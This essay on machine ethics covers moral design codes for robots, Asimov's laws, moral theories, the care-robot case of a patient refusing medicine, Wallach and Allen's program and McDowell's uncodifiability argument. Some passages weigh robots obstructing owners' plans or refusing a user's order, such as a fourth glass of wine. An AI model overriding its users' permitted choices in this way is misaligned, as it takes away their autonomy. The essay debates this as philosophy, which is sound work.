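# A moral design code for robots: whether human morality can be codified for machines, and who answers for what they do

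## What a moral code for robot designers would be

A moral design code is a written set of moral requirements for robot designers, specific enough to guide what they build. It is part of machine ethics, also called machine morality, which studies how to make machines take moral considerations into account when they act. The science writer Mitchell Waldrop coined the term "machine ethics" in 1987. Roboticists held their first workshop on robot ethics in 2002, and the literature has grown quickly since.

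Robot designers need such a code because robots in hospitals, private homes and city streets act without a person steering each movement, and some of their acts help or hurt people. A person can choose which moral outlook to follow, if any. In *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, the philosopher Peter Asaro (2006) pointed out that a robot's designers must instead choose its moral scheme and build it in. Asaro held that this is true even of robots that learn, since whoever designs the learning method remains responsible for how well it works.

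Nobody has yet produced moral principles for human beings that everyone accepts, but a robot's code can be narrower, because a robot usually does one kind of work in one kind of place. Writing that code may still be very hard, but the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, who built an early ethical robot, argued in Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* that deciding what behaviour is acceptable within such limits is less daunting than devising universal rules.

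### Three things called robot ethics

People use "robot ethics" to mean at least three things, and it is easy to switch between them without noticing. A robot that brings medicine to patients illustrates the differences.

A professional code governs the conduct of engineers. It might forbid them to hide a known fault from the care home that buys the robot, or to test a prototype on patients without their consent. Doctors and lawyers have long had such codes. *A Code of Ethics for the Human-Robot Interaction Profession*, by Laurel Riek and Don Howard, proposes one for people who study or build robots that interact with humans.

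Moral requirements on the product concern the robot and what it does, regardless of who built it or how it works inside. An example is "The robot must accept a competent patient's refusal." The British Principles of Robotics also contain requirements of this type. According to Elektor's *Ethical Robots and Robot Ethics*, the principles are written for people, not robots, and one of them calls for designs that comply with existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy.

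Other rules are for the machine itself to consult. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, gave a simulated care robot two such rules. One forbade the robot to disobey the user's instructions. The other required it to report to a care worker whenever a resident acknowledged a reminder to take medicine but did not take it. The software checked each possible action against both rules and recorded any violation. In some recent robots, the rules are a list of ordinary sentences, called a robot constitution, that designers give to the AI model controlling the robot.

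A moral design code consists mainly of requirements on the product. It depends on professional ethics, because a requirement has little force unless somebody has a duty to meet it. It is less closely tied to the machine's own rules, because a designer can meet some requirements without them. To stop a robot from forcing a pill on anyone, for example, a designer can write a rule against it or give the robot an arm too weak to do it. Even when a robot does have rules, people still have to make decisions about them. The two rules in Ramanayake and Nallur's robot conflict when a resident skips a dose and orders the robot not to report it. Somebody has to decide beforehand which rule takes priority, and that decision belongs in the design code.

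Asaro also covered the ethics of how people treat robots, including whether robots should have rights. A code for designers can leave that question open.

### Asimov's three laws

The most famous rules for robots come from fiction. Isaac Asimov worked out three laws in 1940 with the magazine editor John W. Campbell, and they first appeared together in the 1942 story "Runaround". The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm "through inaction". The Second requires it to obey human orders, except where they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence, except where this conflicts with the other two.

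Asimov's laws are nearly useless to a designer because he left the important words undefined, even though the laws are short, clearly ranked and look sensible. The information systems specialist Roger Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, examined the stories as if they were engineering trials, to see whether such rules could control real machines.

"Harm" is hard to define. It could cover death, a bruise or hurt feelings, and a robot able to detect feelings would have to count hurt feelings as harm. In one of the stories Clarke examined, a mind-reading robot tells people what they want to hear because the truth would hurt them. "Human being" is also hard to define. A designer could describe humans to a robot by skin colour, height or accent, and the First Law would then protect only the people who fit the description. Robots in one of Asimov's novels recognise this danger and define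 humans as members of the species *Homo sapiens*. In another story, two robots conclude that they are themselves human in the sense that matters.

"Inaction" may be the worst of the three. People are always coming to harm somewhere, and an idle robot is failing to prevent it. The philosopher James Moor argued in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* that the First Law, applied thoroughly, might oblige robots to roam the world trying to keep people from harm. A robot assistant at home might obstruct its owner's plans because most plans carry some risk. Asimov had already tried removing the clause about inaction. In his story "Little Lost Robot", engineers delete it because their robots keep rushing to rescue people from doses of radiation that are safe for humans. The shortened law then permits a robot to drop a heavy weight over someone's head, knowing that it can catch the weight in time, and then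 not catch it.

Asimov wrote that the laws had "just enough ambiguity" to keep supplying him with plots. Clarke concluded that a robot under such laws also needs judgment. In Asimov's first robot story, the robot Robbie gets a little girl out of the way of a tractor by snatching her up so fast that it knocks the breath out of her. The First Law by itself does not rank that injury against the harm the tractor would have done.

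The medicine robot runs into the same difficulty. Suppose a patient declines a heart tablet. If the missed dose counts as harm, the First Law forbids the robot to accept the refusal, and the patient's order to stop ranks lower, so the robot must keep pressing and eventually use force. If overriding an adult's wishes also counts as harm, the First Law forbids that too, and the robot has no permitted action. The laws lack an account of harm and of how much a person's own choice weighs against it.

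### Moral theories a designer might draw on

Moral philosophy is the natural place to look for that account. Four theories come up constantly in work on machine morality.

Utilitarianism judges an act by its consequences for everyone it affects. In the version associated with the English philosophers Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, the right act is the one likely to produce the greatest total of pleasure minus displeasure. Critics object that this standard can favour sacrificing one person to benefit many.

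In Kantian ethics, named after the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant, the test of an act is whether everybody could follow the principle behind it. Treating a person merely as a means to someone else's ends is forbidden, even when it would bring about more good. Kant also held that an act has moral worth only when the agent does it from duty, not when it merely happens to match duty.

Virtue ethics starts from character, and in the West it goes back to Aristotle. A person becomes good by watching and imitating good people, and learns with experience to find the mean between two vices, such as courage, which lies between cowardice and rashness. Ramanayake and Nallur, who drew on this tradition for their robot, conceded that it is inherently imprecise and hard to program.

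The British philosopher W. D. Ross held in 1930 that there are several basic duties, such as keeping promises and not harming others. Each is a prima facie duty, meaning that it holds unless a weightier duty overrides it. For example, a person should keep a trivial promise unless breaking it would prevent serious harm. Ross gave no formula for weighing the duties, so anyone who programs them has to add one.

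The Andersons, who favour Ross's theory, did not expect the rivalry between ethical theories to stop the work. They argued that most ethicists would agree on what is permissible in a concrete situation in a robot's ordinary surroundings, and that the machine should not decide on its own when ethicists disagree. This is a reasonable policy for a designer, but it depends heavily on knowing which cases ethicists agree on.

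### Four kinds of ethical agent

A designer must also choose how much moral judgment to leave to the machine. Moor's classification, the usual starting point, has four categories. An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have good or bad effects on people, intended or not; Moor's example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has moral considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security, as a cash machine does when it checks the balance and pays out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent can identify morally relevant information, apply general principles to it and work out what to do when the principles conflict. Moor put Asimov's robots in this category. A full ethical agent can do all this and also has consciousness, intentionality (mental states that are about something) and free will, like a normal adult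 human.

A pill box with an alarm that reminds people to take their medicine has only an ethical impact. If its makers limit it to two alarms per dose to avoid pestering anyone, it becomes an implicit ethical agent. A robot that weighs the danger of a missed dose against the patient's wish to be left alone, and adjusts its behaviour accordingly, is an explicit ethical agent. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen draw a similar line between operational morality, which designers fix in advance, and functional morality, where the machine itself detects and weighs what matters.

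Moor recommended that researchers aim to build explicit agents, considering full agents too ambitious a goal and merely implicit ones too modest. A moral design code does not have to follow this advice, since a requirement such as "do not pester" can apply to both the pill box and the robot. The code also does not need to settle whether machines can be conscious, because "artificial moral agent" usually means a machine built to weigh moral considerations in choosing its actions, whether or not it is conscious or responsible.

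### The patient who refuses a dose

In a case that recurs in this literature, a care robot has to remind a patient to take a medicine, and the patient refuses. This small case exposes most of the difficulties.

The Andersons adapted the case from the work of the medical ethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and programmed a version of it into Nao, a small humanoid robot. Before the robot starts, an overseer, typically a doctor, enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that could follow from missing it and how long that harm would take to occur. The overseer also enters the greatest good to expect from the medicine and how long that good would take to be lost. The robot has three duties: to see that the patient gets the benefit, to prevent the harm, and to respect the patient's autonomy, meaning the patient's right to decide. It can remind the patient, remind again later, accept the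 refusal or notify the overseer.

In Ramanayake and Nallur's version, the resident puts off the first reminder, acknowledges the next one, and still does not take the medicine. The robot can report this at once to an off-site care worker, record the missed dose in a log that the care worker reads several times a week and reset its timer, or remind the resident once more. Another reminder only postpones the choice, even if it seems like a gentle compromise, because a robot that keeps reminding and never reports produces the same outcome as one that merely keeps a log.

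So the designer has to decide how many reminders the robot gives. Too many amount to harassment, and too few may leave a forgetful patient without a medicine the patient wanted. Human practice offers some guidance. Garratt, Tolton and colleagues (2026), in *Medication refusal in residential aged care homes*, interviewed ten care workers, nine residents and seven relatives in Australia, and found that staff commonly offered the medicine again after a refusal, sometimes three or more times. They did this to give the resident time to reconsider, and also because the resident might have forgotten refusing. Only the first reason involves persuasion, since a resident who has forgotten refusing has simply been asked until the answer was yes.

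The designer also has to decide what the robot may say in between. Some of the workers Garratt and colleagues interviewed explained what the medicine was for. Others told small untruths, such as that a relative had paid for the tablets and it would be a shame to waste them, or described hiding crushed medicine in yoghurt. A robot could at least give the same explanations or tell the same untruths, very patiently and at any hour.

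When to tell a doctor about a refusal is a separate decision. The Andersons' robot notifies the overseer only once the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit, because telling too early also violates autonomy. Ramanayake and Nallur scored an immediate report the same as disobeying the resident. Yet the relatives in the Australian interviews assumed that someone would tell them about a refusal, and staff talked about telling both family and doctor. Much depends on the drug. One worker recalled a man who skipped his diuretic on days when he was going out, because it would make him need the toilet, and there seems little reason to report that. Another worker worried about missed antibiotics.

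The hardest part is deciding what counts as a competent refusal. The Andersons assumed an adult, competent patient, which is a fair simplification for a first test, but a care home cannot assume this of its residents. A competent resident may refuse without giving a reason. But competence, as Garratt and colleagues describe it, is a sliding scale that varies with the person's state at the time and the complexity of the decision, and some ethicists would require more competence when more is at stake. The staff they interviewed tended to treat it as either wholly present or wholly absent. Residents also refuse without speaking, by spitting tablets out, hiding them or throwing them over a shoulder, and a robot must recognize these acts as refusals before it can apply any clause about refusals.

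Asking people what they want from a robot helps only up to a point. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) considered a resident who declines a therapy session after the robot's reminder. In this case, all the groups consulted put the resident's autonomy ahead of care. "It should motivate but not decide," one relative said. But one participant put safety first where staff might be unable to find a resident, and a missed dose can be a matter of care or of safety depending on the medicine. *Ethics 4.0*, an experiment with a human or robot nurse whose patient refuses medicine, found that people thought it more morally acceptable to respect the refusal and saw the nurse who did so as warmer, but rated the nurse who overrode the patient as more competent and more trustworthy. The participants were not health professionals, and the pattern was the same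 for human and robot nurses. These findings give no clear guidance to a designer who wants patients both to like the robot and to trust it.

These decisions depend on one another, so they have to be made in order. Designers first need a source for the code's content, such as a moral theory, the law or the judgment of experienced nurses. Sources conflict, and so do patients, relatives and staff, so somebody has to decide whose view the robot will follow and by what procedure. Designers can then write the clauses on reminders, reports to the doctor and competence. Engineers have to turn those clauses into behaviour and test it on realistic refusals, such as a patient throwing a tablet over their shoulder. When a patient is harmed anyway, by missing a dose or by being pressed to take one they had the right to refuse, people will want to know whether the designer, the manufacturer, the care home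 or the doctor who entered the figures is accountable.

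## Wallach and Allen's program for machine morality

Wendell Wallach, a scholar at Yale University's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics, and Colin Allen, a philosopher of science and mind, spent much of the 2000s asking how engineers could build machines that take moral considerations into account. Even critics who think the project is a mistake use their vocabulary.

The program began when an AI journal asked Allen for an article. In *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, an interview from 2010, he recalled that a leading AI researcher had listed ethical behaviour in machines among the problems where philosophers could help. Allen is not an ethicist, so he took the idea to Gary Varner, a colleague who was. In 2000 they and Jason Zinser published "Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent", on whether a computer could compute what theories such as Kant's or Bentham's require.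 The paper introduced the term "artificial moral agent". It also raised the problem of what standard such an agent should meet, which Wallach (2007) took up again in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*. Human-like behaviour includes immoral acts that people may not accept from a machine, but moral perfection may be more than any computer can work out.

Allen and Wallach then worked with Iva Smit, a consultant trained in psychology. *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) described the goal as designing agents that act as if they were moral agents. The "as if" let the three put off the question of whether a machine can really be moral, on which they disagreed. Wallach and Allen's book *Moral machines* (2009) addressed engineers who must decide what part ethical theory should play in a machine's control system.

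### A task without a specification

*Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) starts from the premise that engineers are good at building things to a specification, but nobody has written a clear one for moral behaviour. A good chess program wins games and a good robotic vacuum cleaner leaves a clean floor, but it is much harder to say what a good general-purpose robot does. Should it hurry to help a stranger if that delays its owner's errand, and should the owner be able to change that setting? If every option it can find would hurt someone, should it hand the decision to a person, and would it then still be autonomous enough to be useful?

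Wallach and Allen think ordinary product safety does not fill the gap. A robot that unknowingly does harm may be as blameless as a toaster that catches fire, but that does not protect the people it hurts. Designers also cannot foresee everything, because hundreds of engineers, often in different companies, may contribute to one machine, and perhaps none of them understands how the assembled parts will respond to a new situation.

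Allen once drove from Texas to California without using a particular credit card. When he tried to buy fuel with it near the Pacific coast, the card company's computer had flagged his account because it had no record of purchases along the way. A phone call fixed the problem. Being refused fuel is rarely a serious moral matter, as the 2006 paper acknowledged, but an automated medical system might refuse somebody an operation. Allen later described the book's basic premise in similar terms, saying that most machines then making harmful decisions had no way to take that harm into account.

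People agree on some moral questions even without a specification. Allen thought that philosophers give the impression that people disagree about everything because they test their theories on hard cases. Utilitarians, Kantians, Christians and Buddhists can all agree that it is wrong to stab the stranger in the next seat on a train. They can also agree that anyone we harm has some moral claim against us, although they may differ over what counts as harm. The designer of a medicine robot can take a fair amount from this common ground, such as a ban on giving people the wrong drug, but it offers little guidance on what the robot should do when a patient refuses a drug.

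### Autonomy and ethical sensitivity

Wallach and Allen place machines on two dimensions, autonomy and ethical sensitivity. Autonomy is how much a machine can do without a person directing it. Ethical sensitivity is its ability to take in morally relevant information and use it to choose what to do. Yale Scientific's *Machine Morality*, an article written with Wallach's help, puts a hammer at zero on both. A thermostat senses the temperature and can turn on a furnace, so it has a little autonomy and a little sensitivity, though not to anything ethical.

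A machine can have considerable autonomy but no sensitivity to ethical considerations, or the reverse. Allen and colleagues described the driverless trains of 2006 as "ethically oblivious", even though these trains already carried passengers with nobody steering them. The Andersons' program, which gives advice on informed consent in medicine, deals with ethical considerations but leaves every action to a person.

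Operational morality is low on both dimensions. It suits machines that have few options and work in fairly closed surroundings, where designers can anticipate each situation and choose the right response in advance. Yale Scientific gives the example of a care robot whose patient refuses medication. Designers can anticipate the refusal and program the robot's response.

A machine needs functional morality as its surroundings become more open and its options increase. It then has to detect the morally relevant features of a situation itself and choose accordingly. The Andersons' medicine robot is a modest example, though a doctor still supplies its figures. Allen said in 2010 that there was little work of this kind beyond a few projects. He and Wallach chose the word "functional" to acknowledge that such abilities may fall short of a human's.

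Full moral agency, which adult humans have, is at the far end of both dimensions. The 2006 paper's closest example of a machine at this level was HAL, the murderous computer in *2001*, or preferably a kinder version of him. Allen considered it an open question whether machines' moral agency has any limits, but neither he nor Wallach wanted the program to depend on the answer.

The boundary between operational and functional morality is not sharp, as the case of the refusing patient shows. In a 2018 talk, Wallach described this case as simple on one level but not necessarily simple to solve fully. A designer can easily foresee that patients will refuse, but it is much harder to foresee every possible cause, from a day out to a lapse of memory. The more such cases the robot has to tell apart for itself, the further it moves from operational towards functional morality, even if its task stays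 the same.

### Constraints and bounded morality

Allen and colleagues seriously considered treating ethics as one more set of constraints on a program, as an engineer might. A constraint can be specific, such as obeying the posted speed limit, or abstract, such as never harming a human being. It can also be hard, meaning the machine may never violate it, or soft, meaning the machine may stretch it in pursuit of another goal. Ethicists distinguish absolute duties from prima facie duties in the same way.

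For the medicine robot, "never force a tablet into a patient's mouth" would be a sensible hard constraint. "See that the patient gets the dose" would have to be soft, because a competent patient's refusal outweighs it. Building a moral robot would then mean finding the right constraints and a formula for settling conflicts between them.

Allen and colleagues called the likely result "bounded morality", in which a robot behaves inoffensively as long as every situation it meets fits the general constraints its designers predicted. If they didn't foresee a visitor offering to take her mother's tablets in to her, the robot might hand them over without violating any constraint and never learn whether the mother took them.

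A written code has the same weakness, since the people who write it can only include clauses about what they foresee. They can reduce the damage by limiting where the robot may work and requiring it to fetch a person when a situation is unfamiliar. But that assumes the robot can recognize an unfamiliar situation, and the robot with the helpful visitor would have detected nothing unusual. Wallach calls this the "frames problem", which is how a system can determine that it is in a morally significant situation, which information bears on it, and whether it has enough.

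### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid designs

In a top-down design, the engineer programs the machine with a moral theory or a set of rules, which it uses to rank its options. Wallach explained in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009) that utilitarianism is hard to program, although it looks like the easiest theory because it tells us to calculate. The machine would need extensive knowledge of the world, human psychology and the effects of actions. It would also need a measure of utility and a point at which to stop calculating, because the consequences of an act have no obvious end. For example, a missed heart tablet may affect the patient's heart tonight, his confidence in the robot next week and his daughter's decision about whether he can go on living alone. Allen called this a "computational black hole", meaning that the rules require more information than any machine could gather and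 process.

Simple rules avoid the long calculation, but they are hard to write precisely enough to apply unambiguously everywhere. Allen gave the example of a rule against borrowing a tool without asking, which a decent agent should sometimes break. Principles can also recommend incompatible acts, or no act at all. Still, a top-down design makes its moral commitments explicit, and its rules can be used to explain a decision afterwards. Wallach also granted that a single theory might predominate within one field, as cost-benefit reasoning does in finance. Design becomes harder when a machine works in several fields and has to balance their standards.

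In a bottom-up design, the engineer supplies examples, rewards or a simulated evolution, and the machine develops dispositions to behave in certain ways without anyone having to state the rule. The approach is modelled on the moral education of children and the evolution of cooperation. Such systems can respond to new situations on limited information. One advantage over children is that engineers may be able to copy what one machine has learned into others.

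It is difficult to choose what to reward. The medicine robot may learn to nag if it is rewarded whenever a patient takes a tablet, or learn not to mention the tablets if it is rewarded for keeping patients contented. Evolution and learning were also slow, even on computers, and it is often unclear why a complex system produced a particular result. Marcello Guarini trained a small neural network to judge sentences such as "Jack kills Jill; many innocents are saved" as acceptable or unacceptable. His results were mixed, and Wallach took them to mean that the network would also need moral principles, both to judge accurately and to give any reason for its verdicts. Allen and colleagues thought a developmental approach might still be the most feasible, but noted how unreliable the same process is at producing moral human beings.

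Wallach and Allen therefore favoured a hybrid, which Allen likened to Aristotle's account of virtue. Training gives the machine quick and mostly sound reactions. It uses principles mainly afterwards, to judge the outcome and then retrain its reactions or revise the principles. For example, a robot that gives out medicine might accept a patient's refusal and learn two days later that a fever had confused the patient. It would then call a nurse sooner the next time someone's speech was muddled.

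The military roboticist Ronald Arkin had designed something similar for armed robots, with one component that checks an action against the rules just before the robot takes it and another that updates the constraints after a violation. Allen considered his own proposal closer to the updating component. But Arkin treated the rules, such as the Geneva Conventions, as known and fixed, and Allen did not. Allen's approach is a problem for anyone writing a design code, because a clause that the robot can revise no longer binds it. Allen said that the self-correcting hybrid was perhaps where the project "really does slide down the slope into science fiction".

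Wallach and Allen also thought that reasoning would not be enough, whatever its source. Wallach calls the other abilities a robot would need "supra-rational faculties". They include emotions, social skills, having a body among other bodies, and understanding that other people have their own beliefs and wishes. A financial program can do without most of these. A robot in a home needs at least to recognize the feelings of the person in front of it, because anger or distress is evidence that it should reconsider what it is doing. Allen also saw a danger that if a robot looks sad whenever a patient does, the patient may credit it with an understanding it lacks.

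### What the verdict on theory leaves to a code's author

Wallach and Allen wrote in their book that top-down ethical theorizing is "computationally unworkable for real-time decisions". They also doubted that anyone could reduce ethics to a consistent set of laws, given how complex people's intuitions are. The philosopher Peter Danielson quoted both statements in his 2009 review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

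The computational objection applies to decisions made in real time, such as a robot's choice at a bedside, where it has only seconds. It does not apply to a committee drafting a clause, because the committee has months to trace consequences, debate Kant's ethics, ask nurses and change its mind. The objection does count against a clause that tells the robot to maximize the patient's welfare, since the robot must then do the calculation itself.

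In *The Future of Moral Machines*, a 2011 online exchange with the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, Allen suggested that the main role of moral theories may be to identify dimensions, such as overall well-being and respect for others, on which people can evaluate an act once it is done. None of these has to be the machine's reason for choosing the act. On this view, a care home could use the theories to review the robot's logs even if the robot isn't programmed with any of them. Allen thought that no higher principle settles conflicts between the dimensions, so reviewers who disagreed about a case would still have to debate it.

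Danielson thought that Wallach and Allen had given up on top-down design too soon. Two computer scientists, Pereira and Saptawijaya, had already programmed a principle that matched widely shared judgments about trolley cases, in which someone can save five people from a runaway trolley but one other person will die as a result. Their program could also give reasons that people understood. *A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* rests on similar grounds: people can better predict what a top-down machine will do and better scrutinize how it decides. These are good reasons to use explicit rules in a medicine robot, since a nurse on the next shift may need to know why it did not call anyone.

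### Danielson's objections to the framework

Danielson praised the book as an introduction to the field but had larger objections to its framework, one of which concerned its scope. Wallach and Allen wrote about "(ro)bots", a word they coined to cover both physical robots and software agents. They illustrated the need for moral machines with the American power blackout of 2003, when automatic systems shut plants down too quickly for people to intervene. Danielson replied that programs that collect personal data on the web lack this urgency, because a company running them has plenty of time for human oversight, even if it would prefer not to pay for it.

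Danielson also thought that the stress on autonomy led Wallach and Allen to neglect other designs. Engineers often assume that a robot in difficulty should stop and wait for a person, an idea they mentioned but did not pursue. Danielson's everyday example of an alternative was the lift, which is in effect a robot train but has no trolley problems because its enclosed vertical track keeps people out of the way. Surgical robots can work in one of the most ethically demanding settings because a surgeon controls them closely in real time.

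Danielson's remaining objection was to using human morality as the model for robots. Human morality is for general use, whereas a robot with one job may need only the morality of that job. Arkin, for example, could avoid disputes over ethical theory by starting from the agreed rules of war. In human morality, moral agents are also equals, and robots are not our equals. A soldier who threatens or kills a civilian may claim a right of self-defence, but a robot is expendable and has no such right. Danielson suggested learning from our relations with dogs, which we trust to follow some rules under some temptations while their owners remain responsible for them. He added that arrangements for responsibility can affect what engineers should build.

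Much of this helps anyone writing a design code. It is easier to write requirements for a robot that delivers medicine than for a robot in general, and "keep the drugs in a locked drawer that only a nurse can open" is a good clause. Wallach also accepted that a narrower field needs less theory, so the disagreement with him is smaller than it looks. But a special purpose does not always come with agreed rules. Arkin could start from the laws of war, whereas the medicine robot, despite its single purpose, has to deal with a very general moral problem, the conflict between a patient's health and the patient's right to refuse. Waiting for a human is also a problem when the only nurse on the night shift is busy with someone else.

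### Whether to build artificial moral agents at all

Danielson wanted other kinds of moral machine. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) questioned whether anyone should build moral machines. They examined the reasons machine ethicists had given, including Wallach's statement that robots able to make moral decisions would become a "technological necessity", and found none of them good enough. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), eight machine ethicists and commentators each replied separately. They disagreed with one another on several points, and some agreed with the critics.

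In their best argument, the critics distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home is in a morally charged situation because it could hurt somebody, but nobody asks it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, works where lives are at stake, but it only informs the human operator, who decides what to do. If machines can do valuable work in such situations without a moral role, it is not inevitable that anyone will give them one.

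Fabio Fossa, one of the respondents, answered that Corti is the wrong example because it is not autonomous. He argued that if a task calls for moral agency when a person does it, then handing the whole task to a machine hands over the moral role too, whether or not the designers address it. Society can forbid the automation, accept a machine that ignores the moral side of its work, or try to build in some moral sensitivity. Fossa preferred the last option for self-driving cars. The Andersons thought it inevitable that autonomous machines will act in ways that matter ethically, and they too wanted people to keep the decision where the ethics is unsettled. Alan Winfield, a roboticist, agreed with the critics that moral machines of the explicit kind are not inevitable.

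Fossa's test works well on the medicine robot. When a patient refuses a tablet, a nurse has to judge whether to explain, come back later or tell the doctor. A robot that takes over the whole round also takes over that judgment. Designers can return the judgment to nurses by having the robot call one at every refusal, but this is a moral choice too, because patients can then keep fewer refusals private. The critics are right that designers can avoid giving the robot a moral role, but designers still have to decide whether to give it one.

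Van Wynsberghe and Robbins saw no reason why dangerous robots should need moral reasoning when other dangerous machines, such as lawn mowers and lifts, rely on guards and sensors. They argued that if the aim is to prevent harm, people should call these robots "safe", because the word "moral" encourages users to believe that the machine cares about them. The Andersons replied that ethics involves more than avoiding harm and sometimes requires causing it. For example, a robot minding a child might rightly push him over to stop him running in front of a car. Adam Poulsen, who works on care robots, wanted to combine moral and safety design in one machine, with safety always taking priority. His example is an autonomous wheelchair that lets an impatient user take the controls, to preserve the user's independence, but takes back control if a collision is close.

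Machine ethicists had also argued that complex robots need moral reasoning because nobody can predict what they will do. The critics proposed restricting where such robots operate. The designers of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, may not know its next move, but this harms nobody because it can only play Go. The critics also found it inconsistent to call a machine unpredictable and ask the public to trust it. They wanted the public to trust designers and the development process instead, supported by codes of conduct and certification. This argument fits well with a design code, which could supply the standard for certification. It works less well for machines with many uses. Erica Neely, another respondent, pointed out that a general-purpose machine will face many kinds of situations, some of them moral, and that having a person intervene each time may be impractical.

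The critics asked whether a robot should refuse improper orders, and gave the example of an elderly person at home who sends the robot for a fourth glass of wine. Fetching the wine may contribute to bad health, but refusing restricts the person's freedom. The critics also doubted that machines could be better moral reasoners than people, since there is no agreed standard for judging this. Even if machines were better, people who handed over their moral decisions might lose the skill of making such decisions themselves. The Andersons saw an advantage in machines that follow a principle without being carried away by emotion, provided that the machines can recognize the emotions of others.

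Van Wynsberghe and Robbins called for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. Winfield thought this premature in 2019, because the only such robots were a handful of laboratory prototypes. If they ever became practical, he wanted public consultation first and stricter regulation than for ordinary robots. Poulsen would allow care robots only "limited moral freedom", meaning that they adapt to a patient's values within situations designers have set in advance. This is close to the bounded morality of 2006, but presented as a recommendation.

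### The program in the age of learned models

In his 2018 talk, Wallach said that there had been little progress in building moral machines since the book, which he said had been so far ahead of its time that it was perhaps just becoming contemporary. Meanwhile, AI researchers had begun to speak of "value alignment", the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. When the computer scientist Stuart Russell first presented the idea, he suggested that machines might learn values by observing human behaviour. Wallach told him that this sounded like a bottom-up approach to machine morality, but by Wallach's account, Russell had no idea what Wallach meant. The two later ran a project that brought the separate research communities together.

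Delphi, a program from the Allen Institute for AI (no relation to Colin Allen), gave them a clearer test. It was a language model trained on people's moral judgments, and it answered a user's description of an act with a short verdict such as "it's wrong". In Carnegie Council's *Any progress in building moral machines with Colin Allen*, a podcast that Wallach co-hosted, Allen described how easily users could get bad verdicts from it. Delphi answered that mashing potatoes "violently" to feed one's children was wrong, and that genocide was acceptable if it saved enough people. Allen got it to answer that putting such a system on the internet was unacceptable. Its makers had rejected top-down design on the grounds that centuries of philosophy had produced no result. Allen objected less to that than to their conclusion that learning alone would be enough. He had been recommending a combination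 of the two since 2000.

Delphi came out in 2021, and its mistakes are poor evidence about today's far more capable models. These models have weakened some of Wallach and Allen's doubts about learning. A robot run by a large language model can recognize "not today, love, I'm off to my sister's" as a refusal with a reason, although no designer listed that sentence. It does so without calculating every future consequence, which fits Allen's view that a moral agent must mostly react from trained dispositions. Operational morality is less applicable to such a robot, because nobody can write out in advance everything it may do. As with earlier bottom-up systems, it is often unclear why a learned model gave one answer and not another.

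Designers who give such a model a robot constitution are building a basic hybrid, with written principles on top of learned reactions. In Allen's version, the machine would review its own conduct and then retrain itself or reform its principles. If the manufacturer instead collects the failures, rewrites the principles and retrains the model, people keep control of the principles, but the robot goes on making the same mistake until they correct it.

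Allen's later work has moved towards those people. In a project called "Machine Wisdom", he and the philosopher Brett Karlan asked how to bring an understanding of the limits of one's own knowledge into each stage of a product's life, from the first idea through design, programming and marketing to use. Allen wondered why drivers of partly automated cars, unlike pilots, do not train in a simulator on the situations where the software is likely to fail. He answered that neither the companies nor the customers much want it. Care home staff could rehearse a robot's failures in the same way, for instance by playing a patient who agrees to take a tablet and then hides it under the pillow.

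## Whether morality can be written down as rules

Wallach and Allen doubted that anyone could reduce ethics to a consistent set of laws. Philosophers call a stronger form of this doubt uncodifiability, the thesis that no finite set of rules captures what a morally competent person would judge right. If the thesis is true, every moral design code will eventually give a wrong answer, however carefully it is drafted. But rules can fail in more than one way, and what a designer can do about a failure depends on its cause.

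### Aristotle on general laws

In *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle told readers to expect only as much exactness as a subject allows, and he thought ethics allows little. Wealth and courage are good, for example, but wealth has ruined some people and courage has killed others.

In a later chapter, *Of equity*, Aristotle applied the same thought to law. Legislators have to write in general terms, even about matters where no general statement is correct, so they write what holds in most cases, knowing that it fails in some. He attributed these failures to the nature of human action, not to the law or the lawgiver. When an exceptional case comes up, he thought the right course was to correct the law as the lawgiver would have done if present. He compared such a ruling to the lead rule that masons bent to the shape of each stone in the Lesbian style of building.

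Aristotle thought that a well-made law could still need correcting, and he did not take this as a reason to do without laws. His view is fairly encouraging for anyone drafting a moral code for robots, provided that someone is there to correct it. A robot at a patient's bedside at night may have no one to correct its rules.

### McDowell's argument

The modern argument comes from the philosopher John McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*. It runs roughly as follows:

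1. A virtuous person reliably judges what a situation requires, and this reliability is a kind of knowledge.
2. If the knowledge consisted of principles, one could deduce each right judgment from a principle and the facts of the case.
3. No set of principles makes this possible, because any code, applied mechanically, will in some cases give an answer that its own author thinks wrong.
4. So the virtuous person's knowledge does not consist of principles.

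In McDowell's example, a kind person notices when other people's feelings are a reason to act, and acts accordingly. But sometimes the important fact is that someone else has a right, even though respecting it will upset the person whose feelings are at stake. A really kind person must recognize these cases, and so needs a sense of fairness too. McDowell extended this argument to all the virtues and concluded that they are a single complex sensitivity to what situations require.

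In the second step, the medicine robot would deduce that it should accept a patient's refusal from two premises: a competent patient's refusal should be accepted, and this patient is competent and has refused. McDowell denied that anyone's moral outlook fits into premises of this kind. A rule can give an answer its author thinks is wrong, even if the author hasn't changed their mind, because the rule never captured everything the author thought.

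The argument depends mostly on the third premise, yet McDowell gave it surprisingly little direct support. He thought it should be obvious "to an unprejudiced eye" and cited Aristotle. He spent most of his effort answering the objection that moral judgment without rules would be arbitrary, because acting rationally means acting consistently and consistency seems to require a rule.

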